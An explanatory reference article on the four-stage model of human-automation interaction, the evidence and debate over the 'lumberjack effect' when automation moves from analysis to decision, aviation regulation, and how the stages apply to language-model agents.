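# The Four Stages of Automation Applied to Language-Model Agents

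## What are the four stages of automation, and how did designers use them?

Automation means giving a machine a function that a person performs or could perform. The degree of automation can vary. An autopilot can hold a heading while the pilot does everything else, or it can fly most of the route. Engineers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have long studied how much of a job to automate, especially in aviation and nuclear power, where errors can kill. One of the field's best-known frameworks divides automation into four stages, from taking in raw data to carrying out an action, and lets the designer choose a separate level of automation for each.

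In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions should be automated, and how far. Computers could by then take over part of almost any task in a cockpit or an air traffic control centre, so technical feasibility did little to settle the question. The choice mattered because automation changes the work left to people and can add the job of coordinating with the machine. When a computer flies the plane, for example, the pilot has to program it, watch it and sometimes overrule it.

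### From raw data to action

The model is based on a simple account of human thinking, in which a person takes in information, makes sense of it, decides and then acts. Parasuraman and colleagues gave each step a machine counterpart. They acknowledged that the account is a simplification, since the steps overlap in practice, but thought it was good enough to design with.

*Information acquisition* is the sensing and registering of data. A radar that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern automates this stage at a low level. At a moderate level, the system also organises the incoming data. For example, electronic flight strips, the records an air traffic controller works from, can list aircraft by priority, and a radar display can highlight an aircraft that may have a problem. At a higher level, the system filters the data and can hide some items altogether.

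*Information analysis* involves working memory and inference. Some cockpit displays project the future course of a nearby aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to extrapolate it mentally. A more elaborate display helps controllers at airports where two runways converge. It projects the approach path of one aircraft onto that of the other, so the controller can see the spacing directly.

*Decision selection* is the choice among alternatives. Examples of its automation include expert systems, which are programs built from if-then rules that prescribe a specific choice under given conditions. One such program plans a pilot's route around bad weather.

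*Action implementation* means carrying out the choice, with the machine replacing the person's hand or voice. When an aircraft leaves one controller's sector for the next, the first controller decides to transfer it and presses a single key, and the system carries out the transfer. The 2000 paper also lists, as a minor example of this last stage, software "agents" that track how someone uses a computer and take over certain sub-tasks.

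The most important distinction in the model is between analysis and decision. Both stages deal with uncertainty and can involve heavy computation, but for Parasuraman and colleagues, only a decision depends on assumptions, explicit or implicit, about how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

When two aircraft are on converging courses, a display may project that they will pass within two miles of each other in four minutes. The accuracy of that projection doesn't depend on how anyone weighs delay, fuel or the risk of collision. A program that recommends turning one of the aircraft left relies on a ranking of those outcomes, and its recommendation is only as good as that ranking. A rule such as "turn the later arrival" implies a ranking even if the programmers never decided how much a minute's delay matters.

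The 2000 paper makes this point in words, and the notation of decision theory makes it shorter. Analysis estimates P(o | d), the probability of an outcome o given the data d. A decision picks the action a for which the sum

Σ P(o | a, d) × V(o)

over all possible outcomes is largest. The new ingredient is V, the value of each outcome. Two controllers who agree on every probability can still choose differently, because they value the outcomes differently. A machine that makes the choice has to get its V from somewhere too.

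### Levels and profiles

Choosing which stage to automate is separate from choosing how far to automate it. For decisions, the four-stage model uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed earlier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents, traces the scale to Sheridan and Verplank's work on operating undersea equipment remotely.

| Level | What the computer does |
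|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
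| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |

Two systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground differ by three levels of automation. The ground proximity warning system in airliners is at level 4 because it recommends one manoeuvre, which the pilot may ignore. A system then proposed for combat aircraft was at level 7 because it would take control if the pilot did not. The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most, because the system no longer needs the person's approval and acts unless the person vetoes the action in time.

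From level 5 upward, the scale covers execution as well as choice, so it does not fit the other stages well. The model instead places each of those stages on a continuum from low to high, with examples but no numbered levels. Designers do not seem to need all ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) graded systems in which a person and a program share the work of exploring data, and found only five of the ten levels in use. The highest was level 7, at which the system acts on its own and then informs the person.

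Rating each stage separately gives a system a profile of automation levels instead of a single grade. Parasuraman and colleagues described two such profiles. System A has moderate to high automation of acquisition and low automation of analysis, decision and action, so the machine gathers information and the person does nearly everything else. System B has high automation at all four stages. Saying only that B is more automated than A omits most of what a designer would want to know, such as how much each stage is automated.

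A profile can also rise and fall across the four stages. Suppose a control room has a radar display that highlights problem aircraft, a display that projects approach paths, and the one-key transfer between sectors, but nothing that advises the controller on what to do. Acquisition and analysis are highly automated, decision is at level 1, and action is highly automated again. The controller makes every choice, but gets a great deal of help with the information needed to make it and has almost no work to do in carrying it out. A single scale from manual to automatic cannot describe such a system. The model also allows for adaptive automation, in which a level changes during use, for instance when the operator's workload passes a threshold.

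### How to choose a level

The designer picks one of the four stages, proposes a level of automation for it, and asks how that level would affect the people who work with the system. Parasuraman and colleagues named four things to check: mental workload; situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of the system's current state and of what will happen next; complacency, or too little checking of a machine that usually works; and the loss of skills through disuse. If the effects are bad, the designer adjusts the level. Once a level passes this human-performance test, the designer considers secondary criteria, chiefly the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors, and may adjust the level again. The designer then repeats the process for the next stage.

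In the paper's hypothetical example, research on a system shows that performance is better at level 4 than under manual operation, and worse above level 6. The human-performance test then limits the choice to levels 4 through 6, and the designer uses reliability and cost to choose a level within that range. Because the procedure starts with evidence about human performance, a designer has little evidence to start from if nobody has run the experiments or built a model that predicts their results.

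To weigh the consequences of errors, the paper used the ordinary definition of risk, which is the harm an error would cause multiplied by its probability. The same error rate can therefore justify quite different levels of automation. A program that misjudges one case in a thousand may be fine for choosing which of two equally safe gates an aircraft should use, but the same rate would be alarming if a misjudgment put two aircraft on crossing paths.

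The paper applied the procedure to future air traffic control. It allowed high automation of acquisition and analysis, which it jointly called *information automation*, provided that the automation proved reliable. It recommended high automation of decisions only where the risk was low. For other decisions, the computer should at most suggest a preferred option, which is level 4 in the table. For example, if one aircraft has to climb through the path of another, the computer may offer ways to resolve the conflict, but it should not choose one without the controller.

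Their reason is that when the machine fails, a controller or pilot may have to take over in abnormal conditions, sometimes within seconds. Someone who has been watching a computer decide may not know what the aircraft are doing and why, as they would if they had been making the decisions themselves with good information. Experiments on failed automation had begun to show the harm this causes. Reliable information automation avoids much of this trouble because the person still makes the decisions and stays practiced at making them.

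Parasuraman and colleagues still accepted full automation of decision and action where a person could not respond in time. In a nuclear power plant, for example, certain serious faults cause the control rods to drop into the reactor core and shut it down with no operator involved. If designers did use a high level of decision automation in a risky setting, Parasuraman and colleagues wanted them to keep some manual work at the action stage, as a last chance to catch an error. That step helps only if the person checks the decision, and a pilot can press "accept" on a flight plan without reading it.

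### The stages in regulation

Before the four-stage model, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) used a similar scheme with three dimensions, which combined the acquisition and integration of information into one. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, takes a definition of automation from that report and also sets out levels of automation from high to low.

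The clearest current use of the stages is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) classification of AI systems, set out in a March 2024 concept paper that explicitly credits the 2000 model. At Level 1A, the machine supports information acquisition or analysis. At Level 1B, it supports a decision that the person makes. From Level 2 upward, it carries out actions automatically, and the sub-levels differ in how much authority the person keeps over its decisions: full at 2A, partial at 2B, limited at 3A, and none at 3B.

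EASA had to define where analysis stops so that applicants could tell whether their system is 1A or 1B. Sorting, integrating and predicting all count as 1A. Presenting courses of action to choose from counts as 1B, even if the system suggests only a single radio frequency that the user may accept or amend. This test is more practical than the one Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000, which was whether costs and values had entered the computation. An inspector can see on the screen whether a system presents options, but often cannot see what entered the computation.

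EASA gives a system that fits several levels one fixed label, the highest of those levels, and its guidance warns applicants against splitting a system into small functions when they classify it. This makes sense for a regulator who wants a single answer about how much evidence to demand, but a single grade for the whole system doesn't show its profile across the four stages.

The scheme is still growing. A new version of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities includes a Level 0, "non-decisional information automation", for systems that acquire and analyse information with no link to decision-making. Regulation therefore still distinguishes between informing and deciding, at least in aviation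 and air traffic control.

### The language-model agent

Language-model agents now raise the question most sharply. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. On its own, it can only write. An agent combines a language model with ordinary software that turns its text into actions. *Relational Archetypes* (2026), which compares agents with self-driving vehicles, describes this as a compound system made up of a general-purpose model and "scaffolding" that supports reasoning, memory and the use of tools. Engineers commonly call the surrounding software the *harness*.

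Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes first-hand how the parts of Codex, a programming agent from the AI company OpenAI, work together. The harness first assembles the *context*, all the text the model will receive. The context contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the computer the agent is working on, and the user's request. The model then responds with either a final message to the user or a *tool call*, a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a command, search the web, or edit a file. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the context, and sends the enlarged context back to the model. This cycle, called the *agent loop*, repeats until the model writes a message and requests no more tools.

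In Bolin's running example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The model first produces reasoning text, which the harness receives as a summary, and a request for a command that displays the file. The harness runs the command and appends the reasoning, the request and the file's contents to the existing context. Each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the model processes the full history each time. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The harness therefore replaces a long history with a shorter version when the text passes a threshold.

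Claude Code, a similar product from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, works in much the same way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with a user who asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In terms of the four stages, reading files looks like acquisition and editing them looks like action. Analysis and decision are harder to place, because the list has no separate step for working out what is wrong or choosing a repair. Anthropic divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that "these phases blend together".

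People who classify agents have mostly used a single scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role, which from lowest to highest autonomy are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance as they rise. The scale is useful for describing a user's overall involvement, but it was not designed to describe an agent that may search and summarise freely but must leave every choice to a person, roughly as Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for risky work.

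To give an agent that profile, a designer would need to set the level of automation at each stage separately. In an agent, one model repeatedly reads the results, reasons about them and writes the next tool call, all in a single growing text. Can the four stages still be told apart in such a system, and can anyone still set them separately?

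## What does it cost people when automation moves from analysis to decision?

Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to be more cautious about automating decisions than about automating analysis, and they had some experimental evidence for this. Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people an automated aid for a simulated air-defence task. Some participants received status information, the aid's assessment of what a target was, and others received a recommendation about what to do. Both were about equally useful as long as the aid was reliable, but wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

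Someone who reads "probably hostile" still has to work out what to do, and may notice while doing so that something doesn't fit, whereas someone who reads "engage" can skip that work. This is a plausible reason for the difference, but a designer can't tell from one experiment on one task whether the pattern holds in other jobs, or how large the effect is.

### The lumberjack effect

Human-factors researchers call the general pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. While the system works, more automation should make surgeons faster, more accurate and less burdened. If it fails or makes an error, surgeons with the more automated version should see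 their performance suffer more. Because the effect is a trade-off, a full test has to measure performance both when the system works and when it fails.

"DOA" in the title stands for *degree of automation*, a ranking that combines the stages of automation with the levels. One system ranks above another if it has a higher level at the same stage, a later stage at the same level, or both a higher level and a later stage. The ordering does not rank two systems when one has the higher level and the other the later stage, as with a fully automatic diagnosis with no treatment advice and a rough diagnosis followed by a short list of treatments. Ranking those two would require a common unit for stages and levels, which nobody has.

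Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues used this ordering in a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation, and the ordering could rank every pair compared.

The team separated two kinds of performance. *Routine performance* is how well the person and the working automation do the task together. *Return-to-manual performance* is how well the person does after the automation fails completely and they have to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that people who take over can be slower or less accurate than people who never had automation.

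Few of the 18 experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team could not average effect sizes in the usual way. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by performance. They gave two conditions the same performance rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau (τ), a rank correlation, to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Using tau also meant they did not have to assume that each step up in automation is the same size.

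Suppose an experiment compares three systems for air traffic controllers. System A projects the paths of aircraft, system B also recommends a manoeuvre, and system C also carries the manoeuvre out. Their automation ranks are 1, 2 and 3. Suppose also that controllers perform significantly better with C than with A or B, but that A and B don't differ significantly. The performance ranks are then 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Two of the three pairs (A–C and B–C) agree, because the more automated system also has the better performance. The third pair is tied. With the usual correction for ties,

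τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs untied on automation × pairs untied on performance)

= (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) ≈ .82

A tau of +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means it got worse with every step. The team calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
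| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |

As the lumberjack effect predicts, more automation went with better routine performance, lower workload, worse recovery after a breakdown, and a poorer grasp of the situation. The strongest result is for routine performance, which improved in 12 of the 16 experiments. The other results are more mixed. Five of the nine experiments on return to manual control found that more automation made it worse. For situation awareness, five of 11 experiments found a loss, four found no effect, and two found a gain. The average effect on workload was not statistically significant, and in two experiments people reported much higher workload with more automation.

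These numbers are also a poor measure of effect size. A gain of one second counts as much as a gain of one minute if both are significant, and in an experiment with only two conditions, a single significant difference produces a score of +1 or −1. A real difference counts as zero if the experiment is too small to detect it.

The meta-analysis gave little support to earlier researchers' suggestion that a medium degree of automation might be best because it could help people while keeping them involved. The team found no degree of automation up to which people got the benefits without drawbacks, and concluded that each increase probably adds some risk.

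### The critical boundary

The team then looked for factors that made the trade-off stronger or weaker. They found no clear influence from participants' training and expertise, the number of tasks people had to do at once, or the design of the displays. The trade-off was stronger in six experiments where the degree of automation crossed from supporting information analysis to supporting the selection of an action. For these six, they reported an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 overall. They called the line between analysis and action selection a critical boundary.

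This is the most direct statistical support for the advice of Parasuraman and colleagues, so the number of experiments behind it matters. There were six, by Crocoll and Coury, Cummings and Mitchell, Manzey and colleagues, Reichenbach and colleagues, Rovira and colleagues, and Sarter and Schroeder. The team published the following results for each.

| Experiment | Participants | Routine τ | Return-to-manual τ |
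|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury (1990) | Students | +.71 | No value |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | Military personnel | 0 | No value |
| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | Students | +.91 | −.82 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | Students | +1 | −1 |
| Rovira and colleagues (2007) | Students | +.84 | No value |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | Airline pilots | +1 | No value |

Only two of the six have a return-to-manual value. Their average is −.91, which matches the published −.90 apart from rounding, so the published figure appears to come from two experiments with students. The same three researchers (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The six routine values average about +.74, not the published +.68, but this difference changes little.

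The overall return-to-manual result depends heavily on the same two experiments. The other seven average only about −.17, which would not be significant on the team's test (t ≈ −1.2, where about −1.9 is needed at the 5% level). The boundary may also be a chance finding, because the team singled it out after trying several other explanations on the same data.

This small body of evidence supports only the claim that, in two laboratory tasks, students coped worse with a breakdown when the automation had been choosing actions for them. The values −.90 and −.34 don't show that performance drops nearly three times as much at this boundary as elsewhere. Tau doesn't measure the size of the drop, and experiments that cross the boundary may also cover a wider range of automation than those that don't.

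But the four missing values aren't evidence against the boundary. Return to manual control means that the automation stops and the person takes over, whereas Crocoll and Coury studied automation that keeps running and gives wrong advice. The meta-analysis counted people who followed such advice as having lost situation awareness, and left the return-to-manual column blank. It also cited Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots as finding better routine performance and worse performance when the automation failed, though the table gives only the routine result. The evidence for the boundary is therefore somewhat stronger than two experiments, but the rest comes from separate findings about bad advice, which don't contribute to the −.90.

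*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), a talk at NASA, described an experiment in which people had to guide a simulated robotic arm past hazards to a target, using three camera views. One group steered by hand. A second group also steered by hand but had automated analysis, in the form of an orange line marking the correct path. A third group had an autopilot that followed the line for them. After several hours of practice, participants completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the system received the wrong coordinates, so the line led the arm into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

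In the normal trials, the line improved speed and accuracy, and the autopilot improved them further. In the seventh trial, people with the autopilot did worst. Those who had only the line had gained much of the routine benefit and lost very little when the line was wrong. This is close to what Parasuraman and colleagues would have hoped for from information automation. However, the experiment was already one of the 18 in the meta-analysis (though not one of the six), so it isn't a new replication. The autopilot also took over both the choice and the execution, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from automating the decision and how much from automating the action.

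### Why choosing might matter

Parasuraman and colleagues based their advice on the idea that choosing an action themselves keeps people aware of the situation, and the team explains the boundary in a similar way. Psychologists have long known that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, which is called the generation effect.

Wickens separates this failure to understand the situation from complacency and from the loss of skills through disuse. An afternoon's experiment can measure complacency to some extent but can hardly measure the loss of skills, so laboratory studies could understate the harm from years of working with automated decisions.

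The evidence that automation harms recovery by reducing situation awareness is weaker than the evidence that it harms recovery at all. In the meta-analysis, the loss of awareness was small and only just significant. Wickens also conceded that a correlation between awareness and performance doesn't prove that one causes the other. More automation might reduce awareness and harm recovery through separate routes. In some jobs, automation might instead increase awareness, because a person with less to do has more attention to spare. The result may depend on whether that attention goes to the automated task or to something else.

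### Does the effect hold for professionals?

The sharpest criticism of the lumberjack effect concerns the four of the 18 experiments in which no students took part. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, set out the results for these four separately and found little sign of the predicted pattern. More automation improved routine performance in one, made it worse in another and had no effect in two. Three measured situation awareness, and none found an effect on it. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured return to manual control, and it also found no effect.

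But these null results are weak evidence. One of the four experiments had only six participants, and another had three in each condition. The six-person experiment used military personnel on a task outside their expertise, so it hardly counts as a study of experts. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, the only one to find a clear routine benefit, tested airline pilots in a full simulator. It is arguably the most realistic of the four, and it did cross the boundary from analysis to action selection.

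*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews worked through scenarios with a computerised system for running written procedures. In one condition they ran the procedures manually, and in the other three the system did progressively more of the work.

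In each scenario the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system and one valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. Further disturbances followed, including an automatic reactor shutdown, and the stuck valve caused trouble again each time. Crews with more automation did not handle this worse, although the lumberjack effect predicts they would. Their workload did not change with the degree of automation, and their measured situation awareness rose.

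Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most basic is that the valve broke while the procedure system worked as intended, and a working system that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to a broken valve. This objection is fair but slightly overstated, because the automated procedure could not continue with the valve stuck and the crew had to step in. The experiment seems to have tested only an easy kind of automation failure, in which the machine stops. In the harder kind, which includes Crocoll and Coury's wrong recommendations, the machine carries on with a wrong step.

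The second objection is about how the experimenters measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. This seems right, and it makes the rise in awareness hard to interpret. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that the meta-analysis had also accepted many indirect measures of awareness. That is true, but it does more to weaken the meta-analysis than to support their own result.

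Wickens and colleagues argued that a sample of eight crews may have been too small to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning had a stronger response to this objection. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which gave them good statistical power, and again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). The effect is either absent in this setting or too small for a fairly sensitive test to detect.

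The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so Jamieson and Skraaning could test only the failure half of the trade-off that they call absent in their title. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought the reports deserved more. Operators may dislike an unfamiliar system for reasons unrelated to awareness, but as professionals they may also sense a risk before it shows up in eight crews' results.

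Neither side paid much attention to whether this experiment tested the move from analysis to decision at all. The system automated the running of procedures, and a written procedure already specifies most of what to do next. So even in the manual condition, the crews were probably making fewer choices of their own than a controller who has to resolve a conflict between two aircraft. If so, the experiment mainly varied how much of the execution the machine did. Its null result is evidence against the claim that more automation of any kind makes failures worse, but much weaker evidence about the effect of moving automation from analysis to decision.

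Accidents are the other source of evidence about professionals. Wickens cites the 2013 crash of an Asiana airliner near San Francisco and the loss of an Air France aircraft over the Atlantic as cases in which people could not cope when automation failed. Such cases show that this can happen even to experienced professionals. But they can't show that a lower degree of automation would have done better, because accident reports leave out the many failures from which crews recovered.

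The exchange ended without agreement. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion and continued to warn designers against applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. Wickens and colleagues accepted that it was still an open question whether the effect applies in real work settings. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since both agree that there are too few realistic experiments.

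### Can better displays remove the cost?

If people lose track of the situation because the machine makes the choices, one remedy is to give some of the choices back, but this gives up some of the benefit of automation. Another is *transparency*, which means showing people what the automation is doing and why, or showing them the raw data it uses. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review of this work, calls the underlying problem an "automation conundrum". The more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice important information and intervene effectively when necessary.

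Wickens described a test by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore, with 48 participants who had some experience of air traffic control. An automated aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. It was perfect for several blocks of trials, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have put an aircraft into conflict with a third one. Conventional radar shows aircraft from above, so a controller can't easily see whether one is about to climb into another. Half of the participants had an additional display that showed the aircraft in profile, with their altitudes.

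The first time the aid was wrong, performance fell sharply among participants without the extra display and much less among those with it. The display also slightly improved performance when the aid was right, and participants who had it gave better answers to questions about where the aircraft were. In this case, at least, the remedy did not require giving up the benefits of the automation.

The participants with the extra display still received recommendations, so they had no more need to generate solutions themselves than the others did, yet they coped much better. This suggests that part of the harm from automating decisions comes from missing information rather than from the loss of choice itself. But the display may also have made it practical to check the advice, in which case these participants were taking back some of the decision.

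The display helped because it showed altitude, the fact that revealed this particular error. A designer who doesn't know how a system will fail may not know what to display. The experiment also had no condition in which automated analysis failed, as Wickens acknowledged, so it doesn't show whether a transparent recommendation is as safe as information alone. Other reviews have found that transparency can improve awareness and recovery from failures, although Jamieson and Skraaning have urged less enthusiasm about it.

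It is reasonable to believe that automation that chooses for people makes its own errors harder for them to catch, and that good information reduces the problem. Crocoll and Coury's experiment, Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots and the robotic arm study all support this, while the nuclear experiment doesn't really test it. The size of the effect is unknown, especially for experienced people, and the −.90 is not a usable estimate of it.

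The size of the loss from a failure matters to a designer, who has to weigh rare failures against small savings in common, routine cases. If a recommendation saves a controller 10 seconds when it is right and loses 200 seconds when it is wrong, it saves time overall only if it is wrong less than about once in 21 cases. If a wrong recommendation loses 2,000 seconds, the limit is about once in 201. The experiments suggest that errors lose more time when decisions are automated than when only analysis is, but they don't show how much more.

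## What would make the stages separable, and were they ever?

A designer who wants a machine to do the analysis and leave the decision to a person needs a system in which the two are separable. "Separable" can mean several things. For example, a program that warns and a program that advises may have separate switches but still exchange data where nobody sees it. This reference uses three working tests to distinguish these meanings, and a system can pass one and fail another. The tests are this reference's own, not established terms in human factors.

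- *Independent setting*: a designer or user can change the level of automation at one stage without forcing a change at another.
- *Inspectable hand-over*: a person can see what one stage produced before the next stage uses it.
- *Containment*: an error in one stage, or tampering with it, cannot widen what later stages are able to do.

### The tests applied to a conflict aid

Wickens divides the air traffic control work of keeping aircraft apart into two tasks, each with its own tool. A conflict detection aid predicts whether two aircraft will come too close, and a conflict resolution aid recommends how to move one of them. In 2021 Wickens put the reliability of detection aids at 70 to 80%, which was still good enough to help controllers. Resolution aids had not yet entered service.

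Controllers could therefore have automated analysis without automated advice, as setting each stage independently requires. Automating advice without analysis is harder, because a program can't recommend a safe manoeuvre without predicting where the aircraft will be. Even if controllers still look for conflicts themselves, the system that advises them must make those predictions.

The levels of automation at different stages can also move in opposite directions. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator with a high setting and a low one, the low one for when the controller's vigilance drops. On the high setting, the system resolved predicted conflicts itself. On the low setting, it highlighted the aircraft if it predicted a conflict within 60 seconds, and the controller had to act. Only the low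 setting also highlighted any aircraft the controller hadn't looked at for some time. It therefore gave more help with taking in information while automating less of decision and action. But the simulator offered only these two combinations, so functions that are separate in the software don't always come with separate controls.

Inspectable hand-over depends on where the person comes in the sequence of stages. If a detector highlights two aircraft and shows how close they will come, the controller sees the analysis before choosing what to do. If a resolution aid takes the same prediction and immediately recommends a climb, the controller can still inspect the recommendation before anyone acts on it, but the aid has already used the prediction. To let the controller inspect the prediction before the aid uses it, the designer would have to make the aid wait until the controller asked for a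 recommendation.

People can also see a result without being able to check it. In the Singapore experiment, every participant could read the faulty advice, but only those with the altitude display could easily check it.

Containment means that an error in one stage can't give a later stage new abilities, though the error can still spread and do harm. Suppose a fault makes an aircraft appear 1,000 feet lower than it is. The detector may miss a conflict, or the resolution aid may recommend a climb into other traffic, and people could die. But if nobody has built a connection that lets the aid send instructions to aircraft, no altitude error, however large, lets it do more than put advice on a screen. Containment also held for the simulated robotic arm that followed a wrong line into a table. The wrong coordinates changed where the arm went but gave it no new abilities.

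### What the 2000 model assumed

Parasuraman and colleagues called their four-stage model almost certainly a "gross simplification" of human information processing. They wrote that in most tasks the stages depend on one another and overlap in time, and that one can also see them as parts of a cycle of perception and action rather than a strict sequence. For example, a controller who is unsure of an aircraft's altitude may ask the pilot to report it. The radio call is an action, but its purpose is to acquire information, and the answer may change what the controller does next.

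The design procedure requires only that a designer can adjust the system's functions one at a time. A radar display can highlight a problem aircraft whether or not perception and judgement are separate processes in the controller's head. The stage names identify which part of a person's work the machine supports or replaces.

The procedure still depends partly on psychology. The advice to automate information more readily than decisions assumes that a person who receives the information will then make a decision. If a controller responds to a highlighted pair of aircraft with a well-practised turn, the machine has only done analysis, but the controller may have decided very little. How often skilled people work like this therefore matters to the model, even if it was never meant as a theory of the mind.

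### Shortcuts in skilled work

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied the operators of industrial plants, sketched an operator with two ways of processing information in *The human data processor as a system component* (1974). A conscious process works one step at a time, has little capacity, and deals with unusual situations that call for deduction or improvisation. A subconscious process works in parallel, has far more capacity, and recognises patterns and guides movement. Rasmussen needed such a process to explain how a person can drive a car while unaware of handling the controls. Only the conscious process looks much like a sequence of stages.

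Rasmussen's *decision ladder* shows how the two fit together in a task. In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987), the decision-maker, a person or a computer, climbs one side of the ladder by observing, identifying the state of the plant, working out what that state implies, and ranking the goals, then descends the other side through planning to action. This full route is close to the four stages, except that ranking the goals is a separate step, whereas the 2000 model counts it as part of decision selection.

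In familiar situations, experienced people often skip most of the ladder and go straight from what they notice to what they do, using an "if this, then that" association. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought that in practice probably mostly novices went through the full sequence. They saw a risk in the shortcuts, since no one's stock of quick responses covers every situation, and they wanted displays that would push experienced operators to reason more fully when it mattered.

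Machines can take the same shortcuts. Rasmussen and Goodstein noted that these associations often made up the knowledge that engineers collected to build expert systems. A rule such as "if the pressure passes this limit, open the valve" produces no diagnosis, so a person has no analysis to inspect. An expert system can therefore automate a decision without having a separate analysis stage.

The psychologist Gary Klein reached a related view by studying people who decide under time pressure. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) traces his *recognition-primed decision* model to semi-structured interviews with fireground commanders. The model is among those of expert judgement from the period of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993).

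*Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), which applies the model to programmers, sets out its steps. The commander recognises the situation as similar to earlier ones, often without conscious effort, and this brings a likely action to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out, changes or replaces it if the imagined result is bad, and carries out the first action that seems likely to work. If the real result differs from the imagined one, the commander reassesses the situation and tries again.

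Suppose a commander thinks of sending a crew in through the front door, pictures the stairs giving way, and decides to use a ladder at the back. The prediction about the stairs is analysis, but the commander makes it only because a candidate action has already come to mind. The commander also takes the first option that is good enough, rather than comparing all the options to find the one with the highest expected value, as the formula from decision theory would require.

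This is a more serious challenge to the order of the stages than overlap in time. It challenges the distinction between them less, because predicting that the stairs will fail is still different from choosing the ladder. The evidence is also limited, because interviews depend on what commanders can remember and put into words, and a process that is often subconscious is hard to report. Later work brought back some of the slower steps. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* describes an extension by Cohen and colleagues in which experts check and correct their first intuition when a case is unusual or uncertain.

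Because of the shortcuts, a designer can separate the stages in the equipment without separating them in the person's work. A display that gives only information may trigger a practised response, and the person may never consider alternatives. The equipment can still pass all three tests, which check what the system allows and what people can see, but not whether they look.

### Functions that depend on one another

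Another line of criticism starts with joint work instead of the individual mind. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue that opened with an article by David Kaber on the assumptions behind types and levels of automation. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms Kaber discussed, including that levels don't address the right design question. Kaber also proposed that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Even so, he wanted to repair the approach by describing in more detail how people respond to each level.

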